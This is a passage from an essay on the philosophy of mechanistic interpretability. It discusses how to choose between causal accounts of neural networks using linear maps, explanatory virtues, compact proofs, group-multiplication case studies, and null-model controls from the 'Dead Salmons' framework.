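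In the small network that copies its input, however, the two descriptions of the hidden layer imply the same result for every intervention, so further tests cannot show whether h3 or the tilted direction "really" carries the signal. Anyone who prefers h3 needs another reason, such as the simplicity of describing the network by its own units.

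## Limiting the alignment map by simplicity, prediction and proof

Describing the copying network by its own units is simpler than describing it by the tilted direction, but simplicity favours an account only if there is reason to expect networks to be simple in that way. Every other limit on the alignment map needs a reason too. If that reason is a fact about how networks compute, one account can be better than another regardless of who is asking, but if investigators merely prefer a certain kind of account, the audience still decides which account is correct. Van Fraassen faced much the same choice in Kitcher and Salmon's dilemma.

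### Linear maps

Most researchers allow only linear maps, usually rotations. This excludes the relabelled circuit for the equality task, in which the new variable B2 was 1 exactly when D1 and D2 were equal. As a formula,

B2 = 1 − D1 − D2 + 2·D1·D2.

The last term multiplies D1 by D2, which no linear map can do. Any other linear map would fail too, because its output would be the sum of one part that depends only on B1 and another that depends only on B2, and no such sum is 1 when B1 and B2 are equal and 0 otherwise.

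The design of neural networks partly supports this limit. Each unit starts by adding up its weighted inputs, so it can compute a linear combination of earlier activations in one step, whereas a product takes more computation. Geiger and colleagues mention a similar rule of thumb in neuroscience, that a later system can easily read out linearly decodable information. But a network may never use such information, just as the equality network never uses information about which item of the first pair is larger.

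A stricter limit would require each variable to have its own set of neurons. Sutter and colleagues call the assumption behind this limit the privileged bases hypothesis, and the assumption behind linear maps the linear representation hypothesis. Neurons have a special status wherever a function such as ReLU acts on each one separately. The copying network has no such function, so its neurons have no special status that would justify preferring h3 to the tilted direction. The stricter limit also excludes too much. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the equality task, researchers could match the algorithm's variables to sets of neurons only after a rotation.

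Researchers have used linear maps to find variables involved in arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and syntax. Most of these studies looked only for linear encodings, so their successes are limited evidence that networks generally encode variables linearly. The clearest counterexample comes from small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, where the direction of a vector records which symbol occurred and its size records the position. For instance, a network might store "A, B" as 1·a + 0.1·b, where a and b are the directions for the two symbols. It would then store "A, A" as 1.1·a, with both positions on the same line, so no linear map could separate them.

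A model trained on games of Othello was another apparent counterexample, because it seemed to store the board non-linearly. Later work found a linear encoding by labelling each piece as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. Whether an encoding is linear can therefore depend on which variable the investigator looks for.

Whether a network encodes a given variable linearly is a matter of fact, but a test that allows only linear maps assumes that it does. Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to decide case by case, and to use linear maps if they have reason to think the relevant features are linear. Even then, allowing only linear maps would not be enough, because they can still produce parasite features.

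### Trading accuracy against complexity

Researchers could count a map's complexity against an account and its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in the account's favour, rather than banning complicated maps. This would have identified the correct algorithm in the experiment where Sutter and colleagues knew which one their network used, since the rival algorithm needed a more powerful map. However, the correct algorithm did not need even a rotation, so training had evidently put its variables into separate neurons. The result is therefore little evidence that preferring simple maps would identify the right algorithm in networks trained in the usual way.

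Researchers had the same problem with probes. A simple probe may miss information that is present, and a complex one may memorise the answers instead of finding them in the activations. Sutter and colleagues list four responses:

- Hewitt and Liang (2019) controlled for how much a probe could memorise, by training it on arbitrary labels as well.
- Pimentel and colleagues (2020) measured the trade-off itself, comparing probes by both accuracy and complexity.
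- Voita and Titov (2020) measured how briefly the labels could be described with the probe's help.
- Burns and colleagues (2023) looked for features without using labels at all.

None of these settled the debate, and Sutter and colleagues expect the same difficulty with alignment maps. Suppose one account has an IIA of 0.92 with a linear map and another has an IIA of 1 with a two-layer map. Nothing in the network determines how large a gain in accuracy justifies an extra layer. The investigator has to decide, unless one account does at least as well as the other at every level of complexity.

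It is also unclear how to measure complexity. Sutter and colleagues could make a map more powerful by adding layers, adding units to a layer, or letting each variable occupy more coordinates. Even a map that scores low on complexity may do more than read what is already in the model. Sutter and colleagues' linear maps sometimes reached a higher IIA than the language model's accuracy, which suggests that even these maps had partly learned the task.

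### Ranking accounts by their virtues

Simplicity is one of several qualities that philosophers of science have praised in theories. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) combine these qualities into a framework for choosing between explanations of a network. A valid explanation must concern the model itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and make testable predictions. They then compare valid explanations by their "explanatory virtues". In the definitions below, E is the explanation.

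| Virtue | Definition |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probability of the observed data, given E |
| Precision | The expected log-probability of data if E is true, which is higher when E makes narrower predictions |
| Prior | The probability of E, given background theory |
| Descriptiveness | The sum of the log-probabilities of the observations, taken one at a time |
| Co-explanation | The log of accuracy minus descriptiveness |
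| Power and unification | The parts of precision that correspond to descriptiveness and co-explanation |
| Consistency | E contains no contradiction |
| Simplicity | The number of entities E posits, its length in bits, or the length of the shortest program that generates it |
| Fruitfulness | The probability, given E, of data that were unavailable when someone proposed it |
| Falsifiability | E makes testable predictions |
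| Being hard to vary | No small edit to E increases the log of its accuracy minus its complexity |
| Lawfulness | E appeals to general laws or principles about neural networks |

Co-explanation measures how much more probable an account makes a set of observations together than they would be if they were independent. Suppose an account implies that the equality network gives the same verdict on (1,1,1,0) and (0,0,1,0), but makes either verdict equally likely. Each observed verdict then has a probability of 1/2. If the two were independent, the probability of both would be 1/4, but the account makes it 1/2. Its co-explanation is therefore log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1 bit.

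The virtues can rank accounts that fit the same data. The two readings of the XOR circuit, "not r" and "s and not r", fit all ordinary inputs equally well. Deleting "s and" makes the longer reading simpler without making it less accurate, so the longer reading is easy to vary and "not r" ranks higher under the framework. But "not r" could still be false. If somebody performed the swap that sets r and s to 0 and the output were 0, "s and not r" would be more accurate and would rank higher.

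Different measures of simplicity can also disagree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers usually count an explanation as simpler if it uses fewer features at a time. Some measured description length instead, which avoided unwanted splitting of features and gave them a principled way to choose the dictionary's size. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity one of the three most important virtues, but acknowledge that the field still lacks a suitable definition of it.

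They distinguish virtues, which make an explanation more likely to be true, from "explanatory values", which are whatever researchers happen to care about. Virtues can therefore justify a limit on the alignment map, rather than just express a preference for it. They rely mainly on earlier philosophical work to show that the items on their list are virtues, and van Fraassen would not accept that claim. One could test it on networks whose algorithm is already known, by checking how often the more virtuous account is correct.

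The claim also assumes that there is a true explanation for the virtues to indicate. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network contains a unique "ur-explanation", an ideal explanation of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They define an explanation as faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies match the network's own, layer by layer. But an algorithm such as the one for the equality task implies values of B1 and B2, which we need an alignment map to turn into activations. Their definition therefore gives a clear target only after someone has chosen the map.

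### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map matches to it, but they think a good explanation should also help us predict what the network will do in new circumstances. They find it hard to see what more than such a map we could ask for if we only wanted to explain a fixed set of inputs and outputs of one network at one moment. We are almost never in that position, because we have seen only a sample of the network's behaviour, we may want to know how further training would change it, and the task itself usually has no sharp boundary.

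They illustrate this with a child who has solved the equality task with shapes and faces, and who can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If she solves the task by comparing the relations within the two pairs, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, what we took to represent sameness represents at most the sameness of faces.

The same test reveals a limit of the hand-built equality network. On inputs of 0 and 1, the equality algorithm passes every swap. Now consider the input (200,0,1,0). Both pairs differ, so the algorithm predicts "match". But the differences are 200 and 1, and the network's output is

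y = ReLU(199 − 0.99·201) = 0.01,

which means "no match". The network in fact answers "no match" whenever one difference is more than 199 times the other. This covers the case in which one difference is 0 and the other is not, so on inputs of 0 and 1 it amounts to the equality algorithm. The account in terms of sizes predicts the verdict on all inputs, and the account in terms of sameness does not.

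Someone who will only use inputs of 0 and 1 may reasonably ignore this. The investigator chooses the range of new cases, just as they choose the question, but they can't choose what the network does with (200,0,1,0).

Requiring correct predictions of new outputs does not always separate rival algorithms, because two algorithms can predict the same outputs but differ in how they describe the network producing them. If a network keeps giving right answers, any correct algorithm for the task predicts its outputs. The alignment map must therefore also be tested on new cases, by using it to predict the results of new swaps. Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind with unfamiliar names. It ruled out the maps they had learned for a random model, but they did not use it to compare rival algorithms in a trained model.

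Geiger and colleagues do give a reason to expect some maps to predict better than others. A network can handle an arrow or a new currency correctly only if it assigns the new item to the right value of an existing variable. If the map picks out states foreign to how the network works, there is little reason to expect the network to do this. They cite experiments by Huang and colleagues (2025), who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how a model would do on altered versions of a task. The method helped in cases that could mislead other methods of prediction.

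They also suggest that learning favours compact algorithms, since these generalise well. If so, the way networks learn partly justifies a preference for simple accounts. But researchers have to establish this claim about training for each type of system.

### Identifiable blocks

Some representation-learning methods come with a proof that, under stated assumptions, they recover the factors behind the data. Often the proof guarantees only that a block of coordinates contains everything about one factor, and doesn't specify how the coordinates within the block divide it up. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) ask whether an intervention on a block keeps its meaning when we re-describe the representation.

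Their main theorem starts from a correct causal abstraction in which each concept has its own block of coordinates. We can change the coordinates within each block in any invertible way, and rearrange coordinates as long as we keep track of which block each one belongs to. These changes preserve every abstraction built on the blocks, while any other invertible change destroys at least one.

A small example shows why mixing blocks causes trouble. Suppose two blocks have one binary variable each, X1 and X2. Let Y1 be 1 when X1 and X2 differ and 0 when they are equal, and let Y2 be X2. This change is invertible. Setting X1 to 0 means writing a constant into one variable in the old coordinates, but in the new ones it means copying the current value of Y2 into Y1. The operation still has the right effects, but it no longer sets a variable to a fixed value, and reading X1 now requires both Y1 and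 Y2.

The relabelled equality circuit mixes D1 and D2 in almost the same way. The theorem gives no guarantee for the relabelling if D1 and D2 are separate blocks, but if they form a single block, the relabelling is a harmless change of coordinates within it. Whether the relabelling is harmless therefore depends on the division into blocks, which the theorem takes as given.

Zaghw and colleagues also assume that the system is deterministic, that the abstraction is exact, and that interventions replace whole blocks. In a small experiment, they trained eleven autoencoders, networks that compress data and reconstruct it, on artificial data whose structure matched the networks' design. One served as a reference, and four of the other ten reconstructed the data well enough to keep. When they translated an edit from the reference network into these four, the normalised error was at most 0.012, compared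 with reconstruction errors of about 0.008.

The theorem is most useful for deciding when two accounts differ only in notation. It does not establish which account of a language model is correct, because nobody has shown that a language model satisfies the assumptions under which the blocks can be identified. If someone showed this, the limit on the alignment map would be a fact about the model, but for now the investigator supplies the blocks.

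### Two accounts of networks that combine permutations

Researchers have tested some of these ideas on the networks that multiply elements of a group. The main example is S5, the group of all 120 ways to reorder five objects. Each network takes two permutations, passes them through one hidden ReLU layer, and scores each of the 120 possible answers.

*A Toy Model of Universality* explains these networks with representations. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each element g, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

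1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the two inputs.
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, multiply ρ(ab) by the matrix of the permutation that undoes c, and add up the diagonal entries of the result. The sum is largest when c = ab, because the result is then the identity matrix.

In the network the researchers studied most closely, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. Using only that part of the scores reduced the error on test data by 70%.

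*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* reports a different algorithm for the same kind of network. In its main example, a neuron adds two numbers. One depends only on where the right permutation, which acts first, sends object 5. The other depends only on which position the left permutation sends to position 1.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right permutation sends 5 to this position | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
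| Left permutation sends this position to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two numbers cancel exactly when the positions are the same, meaning that the combined permutation sends 5 to 1. Permutations that share a number form a coset. If the neuron is active, the combined permutation does not send 5 to 1. If it is inactive, the sum may be zero or negative, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting and final positions, are enough to identify any of the 120 permutations.

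Both papers supported their accounts with interventions, and *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* reports that understanding why the two diverged took extensive effort. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this dispute as a reason to have explicit standards.

### Measuring an account by the proof it permits

Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross found that each account had described part of a larger pattern. In the representation that the networks use most, the matrices shuffle a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, much as the symmetries of a tetrahedron shuffle its corners. They call such a set a ρ-set. Each neuron uses a pair of its vectors, b and b′. Up to scale, the neuron's input from the permutations x and y, and its effect on the score of an answer z, are

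input: bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′, and effect on z: −bᵀρ(z)b′ times the activation.

The vector a is the same for every neuron in the circuit, and each of the 25 pairs has at least one neuron. When we add up the neurons' effects, the score of z depends only on how z differs from the correct answer, with the difference measured the same way for all inputs. If such a circuit gives the right answer for one pair of permutations, it does so for every pair.

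One earlier account correctly observed that a neuron's input weights come from a single representation, and the other that they are constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues prove that these two properties together are equivalent to their description of the weights. But neither account explained how the neurons combine. The representation account did not show how ReLU multiplies the matrices, and the coset account allowed many choices of weights, some of which would make the network perform badly.

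Their account also explains why the networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the first and ten for the second, so a complete circuit needs 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. A program takes the network's weights and an account of them, and works in four steps:

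1. Build an idealised network that fits the account exactly.
2. For each input, calculate a minimum lead that the idealised network gives the right answer over its closest competitor.
3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can depart from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than this limit. On those inputs, the real network must be right.

The resulting guarantee is valid even if the account is false. A bad account can make it weaker, but cannot raise it above the network's true accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and obtained these results:

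| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying all 14,400 inputs | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | – |
| ρ-set account, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| ρ-set account, the 55 networks that fit it | 91.7% | – |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45 networks and 0% for about half. In many of the failures, the researchers found a specific departure from their account, such as a vector a that varied between neurons or missing pairs of vectors. They had not noticed that their understanding was incomplete until the proofs failed. They also could not get a useful guarantee from the representation account alone.

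The interventions had not revealed these gaps. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions from *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* on a network that the coset account could not explain, and the results went in the same direction as before. They conclude that interventions can provide strong evidence against an account but weaker evidence for it. A tight guarantee from a compact proof, by contrast, is strong evidence that the account captures something real, but a guarantee of 0% may only mean that someone translated a good account into a poor proof. The coset account, for example, received a guarantee of 0% even though it was partly right.

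This method handles the unrestricted map well. The map in Sutter and colleagues' theorem has an entry for every input and every mixture that a swap can produce, so checking it would take at least as long as trying every input, and it would not shorten any proof. The method also defines complexity precisely, as the time needed to verify the proof. Whether an account permits a fast proof of high accuracy depends on the network and the account, not on whether an audience is satisfied.

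Investigators still choose to prove accuracy rather than some other property, and they may have to weigh a tighter guarantee against a faster one. The proof also concerns only the network's outputs, so two accounts that exploit the same symmetry could allow the same proof while describing the intermediate steps differently.

The larger difficulty is scale. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* developed the method on one-layer transformers that pick the largest number in a list. It identifies the main obstacle as small, patternless errors that build up from step to step until the guarantee is worthless. It suggests settling for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly on many of the explanatory virtues they consider, but note that nobody knows how to get informative guarantees for much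 larger models.

### Later work on group multiplication

Later researchers have continued to use both vocabularies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks that add numbers the way a clock adds hours. It starts from the hypothesis that these networks use the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem makes it possible, for example, to recover a number between 0 and 14 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. Numbers with the same remainder form a coset. But often only one of the patterns a network learned matched exact cosets. The paper therefore replaces cosets with "approximate cosets", and proposes that these give a single account of both the clock networks and networks that combine permutations.

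The requirement that explanations be hard to vary should discourage loosening a concept after it fails to fit. In its favour, the paper presents the unification as a hypothesis that others can test on further groups. But for permutations it relies on the earlier finding of coset circuits, which Wu and colleagues showed to be incomplete.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, training almost surely leads each neuron to use a single irreducible representation, one that does not break down into smaller ones, together with its complex conjugate. Within that representation, the neuron's weights reduce to a rank-one matrix, the simplest possible form. The input weights that Wu and colleagues found, such as bᵀρ(x)a, also have this form.

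This supports representations differently than a successful swap or a short proof does, because it explains why networks would come to use them. But He and colleagues assume that the network trains on every possible pair of inputs and squares its activations instead of applying ReLU. Their main theorem also does not imply that b belongs to a finite set of vectors that the group shuffles, the part of the pattern that produces cosets.

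### Whether the field has an accepted list

Van Fraassen's defenders need an accepted theory that specifies which factors are relevant to which outcomes. Small networks that learn groups come closest to having one. Mathematicians worked out representation theory long before these networks existed, and He and colleagues have derived part of what the networks learn from how they train. A compact proof can also reveal that an explanation has left out a factor. Together, these give researchers substantial grounds for rejecting an explanation that cites an irrelevant factor, such as the course of the Danube. Even so, the best account failed for almost half of the 100 networks, and researchers still disagree about whether cosets or representations are the more basic idea.

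No such list exists for language models. Researchers broadly agree that an explanation should cite causes inside the model and make predictions that could fail, but this standard applies to explanations in general and doesn't determine whether a carry variable or a helix is relevant to a sum. Ayonrinde and Jaburi complain that current methods rarely appeal to general laws about networks, and compare cataloguing a model's features to naming species of beetle without learning how they evolved. Geiger and colleagues expect the right limits on the map to depend on the system and the task, and nobody has yet worked out those limits for language models.

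Van Fraassen's defence therefore does not yet work for these models. Interpretability researchers can use accepted science to rule out the Danube, but not to choose between two algorithms that both give the right answers, which is the choice they usually face.

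## Fixing the questions first, then measuring which account answers them

Researchers without an accepted theory of relevance could instead say in advance what an account of a network has to get right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first released in December 2025, develops this idea into a statistical framework. Like pragmatists such as van Fraassen, it denies that a network has a single correct explanation, since the appropriate description depends on what people want it for. But it adds that once people state that purpose precisely, finding the best explanation becomes an "objective inference problem".

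### Declaring a task

An interpretability task has three parts:

- μ is a distribution of causal queries. A causal query is a question about the network that has a definite answer, such as what it would output if somebody set a certain unit to 0. The distribution gives each query a weight.
- ℰ is the class of admissible explanations, such as all circuits, or all algorithms with a linear alignment map.
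- D measures the error when an account's answer to a query differs from the true one.

The error of an account e is then

L(e) = the average of D(true answer to q, e's answer to q) over queries q drawn from μ.

The best explanation is the account in ℰ with the lowest error. Researchers get the true answers by running the network, so nobody's opinion of an account affects its error.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a special case, equal to 1 − L(e) when every swap is equally likely and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. For example, the account of the equality network that relied on h1 alone had an IIA of about 0.69, so its error was about 0.31. Probe accuracy is another special case, but its queries concern only runs without interventions.

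The framework also handles Kitcher and Salmon's objection differently than van Fraassen's theory does. "The Danube flows into the Black Sea" implies nothing about what the equality network does when somebody changes h1, so it answers none of the queries. A user could invent a code that turns sentences about rivers into predictions, but those predictions could be wrong. If they were right about every swap, the code would be a correct account of the network in a strange notation.

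### Three accounts with invented scores

Suppose we test three competing accounts of a language model on two kinds of query. Ablation queries are about what the model outputs when someone disables a component, and the others are about what it outputs on new kinds of input. Each account's score is the weighted share of queries it answers correctly, which is 1 minus its error. The numbers below are invented.

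| Account | Correct on ablation queries | Correct on new inputs | Score if ablation has weight 0.9 | Score if weights are equal | Score if ablation has weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 0.915 | 0.775 | 0.635 |
| B | 60% | 95% | 0.635 | 0.775 | 0.915 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For instance, A's score of 0.915 is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60. An engineer who plans to remove parts of the model might choose these weights and prefer A. A tester who wants to predict failures on unfamiliar prompts might reverse them and prefer B. They can disagree about which account is better without disagreeing about any fact. But neither can make C the best account, because A and B score at least 0.60 under every weighting.

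However, winning does not make A true. A still gives the wrong answer for 40% of new inputs, and the engineer has only decided that these errors don't matter much. A fourth account that answered every query correctly would beat the other three under every weighting. The weights affect the ranking here only because all three accounts make mistakes. So the better the available accounts are, the less an audience can influence the result by choosing weights.

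### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can go wrong. The simplest is estimation error, which comes from testing too few cases. If we tried A and C on only ten new inputs, C could easily come out ahead by luck. Researchers should therefore report an uncertainty range with each score. They usually give IIA as a single number, although it depends on which swaps were sampled and often on a search for the map, which could have found a different one.

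Misspecification occurs when no admissible account answers the queries well. The residual risk is the lowest error that any account in ℰ achieves. If C were the only admissible account, it would win automatically, but a residual risk of 0.5 would show a problem with the list of candidates.

Non-identifiability means that several accounts tie for the lowest error. Sampling more queries from the same distribution doesn't break the tie, because the accounts would still tie if we asked every query in it. We can either report all the tied accounts or ask queries from outside the distribution.

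Finally, researchers may measure one thing and claim another. Suppose disabling an attention head lowers a model's accuracy by 30 points. That effect has a single correct value, and anyone can measure it. But it doesn't follow that the model performs the task in that head, since another pathway might be able to do the same work.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

The paper takes its title from a demonstration in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for accidental matches.

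*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the effect in BERT, an early language model, with all its weights replaced by random ones. Given 300 sentences from film reviews, this network had several patterns of activation that correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this better than chance. The network had learned nothing about films or language, but random weights still turn different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which activations go with words like "awful".

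The proposed control is to apply the same method to many null models, such as copies of the network with random weights, and to see how often they score as well as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well) / (1 + number of null models).

If 4 out of 100 null models match the trained network, p is 5/101, or about 0.05. The test is valid for any number of null models, but using fewer raises the lowest possible p. With 20, p can still fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, because it is 1/21 if none of them matches the trained network.

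The control changed the results of three probing experiments, each with 100 null models. In the first, probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from the activations of ordinary, trained BERT. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none of their results differed significantly from those on the random networks. The later layers showed an upward trend, so the result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

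In the second experiment, the probes predicted parts of speech. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat a simple guess. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available from the words themselves and remains after passing through random layers.

The third experiment tested whether Pythia-160m, another small language model, represents where places are. The null models kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for words before the first layer, but used random weights everywhere else. A probe on the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly, and by the end of the network the trained model did clearly better than the null models. This supports the claim that the model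 builds up a representation of location, but if the baseline had been guessing, much of the information already in the embeddings would have been credited to the layers.

### Choosing the right control

Researchers have since used null models to reject or narrow some of their own claims. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on example answers leaves a detectable trace in its activations. The researchers had looked for this trace in the features learned by a sparse autoencoder. When they replaced those features with random directions, the trace was just as clear, at 16.4 standard deviations from the noise compared with 15.9 for the learned features. They still claimed that the trace exists, but no longer that it was evidence about the learned features.

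Sparse autoencoders have done poorly against such controls. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained ones with versions that had some weights left at random values. When probes used the five most useful features, the partly random versions were only 3–8% worse. A version whose feature directions could move only slightly from their random starting points reconstructed the model's activations as well as the fully trained ones, and sometimes better. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar result for automatic scores of how interpretable a feature is.

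A control can also be too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) looked for physical concepts in the activations of networks trained to solve equations from physics. Shuffling a concept's values across points in space and time was too weak a control, because it makes smooth quantities jagged. Every smooth concept passed easily, whether or not training had put it there. The paper instead compared each network with five untrained ones and with networks trained on other equations, and required it to beat 95% of them.

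*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks, which random networks can't show, by disabling circuits identified for other tasks. When the circuits consisted of whole components, this lowered accuracy about as much as disabling the task's own circuit. A large drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that such a circuit explains the particular behaviour.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network "a very low bar". In the invented example, A and B might both beat every null model, and the control would then give no reason to prefer either. The control eliminates accounts that, like astrology, would seem to succeed on anything, but the queries are still needed to choose between serious rivals.

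### Claims that go further than the queries

Joshi and colleagues approach the same problem from the claims that researchers make. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Probing a model for refusal belongs on the first rung, and intervening to change how often it refuses belongs on the second. Questions on the third rung are about a single case, such as what change to the model's activations would have made it refuse a harmful prompt that a user tricked it into answering. An answer holds for that run, and doesn't show that the same change would work against other tricks.

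In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims with the evidence for them. They found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. That share depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use without meaning anything causal. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

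Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions under which the evidence would establish the causal claim. Five of the ten used a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the figures are not estimates for the whole field. An audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would be unlikely to appear.

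Joshi and colleagues warn against undisciplined pragmatism. They argue that success on a stand-in task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the task but fail at the goal. For instance, a team in the invented example that cares about new inputs but tests only ablations would choose A, which gets 40% of the new inputs wrong. Declaring the queries would at least have shown the team that its test differed from its goal.

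### Easy queries

An audience could still declare queries that suit the account it already favours. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that nothing in the framework prevents this. In the extreme case, if the only query were what the equality network outputs on (1,1,1,0), even the answer that combined a fact about the Danube with the conditional "if the Danube flows into the Black Sea, the output was positive" would have an error of 0.

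If one admissible account answers every query correctly, it will still do so when only the easy queries are kept, so dropping the hard ones can at most let other accounts tie with it. For example, in the network that copies its input through two units, the accounts that mention only one unit tie with the correct account if we ask only about ordinary runs.

Suppose the two inputs are equally likely, and we give a weight of 0.1 to the query about setting the second unit to 1. The account that mentions only the first unit gets this query wrong for one of the two inputs, so its error rises to at least 0.05, while the correct account's error stays at 0.

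If every account makes some mistakes, easy queries can do more harm, because they can make a poor account win. For example, many researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each component it uses. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections in the circuit. Both tests have correct answers, but the easier one provides little evidence of whether the circuit's connections alone are enough.

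The paper's remedy is to report the choice, so that readers can see it as an assumption. This works best if researchers report the score for each kind of query separately. Readers can work out how well A would do under their own weights from "95% on ablations and 60% on new inputs", but not from 0.915 alone. They also need to know which queries nobody asked, because changing the weights can't make up for them.

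Some queries also fall outside the framework's scope. In Nyrup and Robinson's example, relatives wanted a coherent story about a patient's illness. Whether a story comforts them can't be a causal query, because it isn't a question about the AI system. The framework explicitly excludes studies of what people find usable or understandable, and exploratory research, whose purpose is to come up with hypotheses rather than test them.

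### The list of candidates

The class of admissible explanations is a choice too. Someone could make C win by leaving A and B off the list. The residual risk of 0.5 would be a warning, but a low residual risk doesn't guarantee that the list is good. If ℰ allows any alignment map, very many algorithms have an error of 0 on queries about swaps, by the theorem of Sutter and colleagues. If ℰ allows only linear maps, the residual risk measures how well linear accounts can answer the queries, so a high residual risk can count against the assumption that a network stores information linearly.

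Even a linear account can answer all the declared queries for the wrong reason. The supposed carry variable in Llama's addition passed the queries about swaps, but a query about removing it helped cast doubt on it. So researchers can't settle on a final set of queries before they start, because they may discover a good query only when they suspect a particular mistake.

Spreading the weight over many kinds of query makes it easier to tell accounts apart, but estimating their errors then takes many more interventions.

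### What to do about ties

Some accounts may tie on every query that anyone has thought to ask. The rival circuits that researchers have counted in small networks often tie in this way. Explanatory virtues such as simplicity can break some ties, but not those between interchangeable units. In this framework, these virtues act as limits on ℰ or as preferences within it.

Whether a tie matters depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that someone who only wants to sort inputs into two classes can use any linear re-description of the activations, since a line can still separate the classes afterwards. Steering a model may only require knowing which block of coordinates carries a concept, while editing a single piece of knowledge may require identifying individual coordinates. Joshi and colleagues leave these proposed minimum requirements for future experiments to check.

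They also suggest how to interpret a tie between accounts. Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same geometry, and nobody asks which is real. In the small network that passes x to its output, we could likewise say that the signal travels through h3 or along the tilted direction. The tests establish the structure that the two descriptions share.

This is close to van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, as Joshi and colleagues recognise. One can use an account to predict and control a network without believing that the account's variables are the network's "real" ones. The difference is that almost everything inside a network can be observed, so an account has to agree with far more than the network's outputs.

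### Explanations waiting to be found

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is more to discover than which account best answers our queries. On their view, researchers are trying to extract the ur-explanation that a network already contains. They defend this with a version of Hilary Putnam's no-miracles argument for scientific realism. Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true.

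Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument twice. First, a network makes accurate predictions about data it has never seen, which would be a miracle if its internal states did not correspond to anything in the world. So there is something to explain. Second, a researcher's account may predict the activations at each layer, and interventions may confirm that the network uses them as the account claims. It would be another miracle if such an account did not approximately match the ur-explanation.

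The argument is strong only if the success is surprising. Since a map could even make Llama's carry change the answer by 7, passing a test of swaps can't be very surprising. Null models help show how surprising a success is, because if a random network can match it, we don't need the account to be true to explain the success. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly anticipate this. They recommend statistical tests of circuits to apply their argument, and suspect that the standards used in practice are much too weak.

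They also say that ur-explanations are unique, but the argument doesn't show this. If two accounts predicted every layer equally well, the argument would support both. It seems better suited to showing that a network has *some* structure that accounts can get right or wrong, which is enough to reject C.

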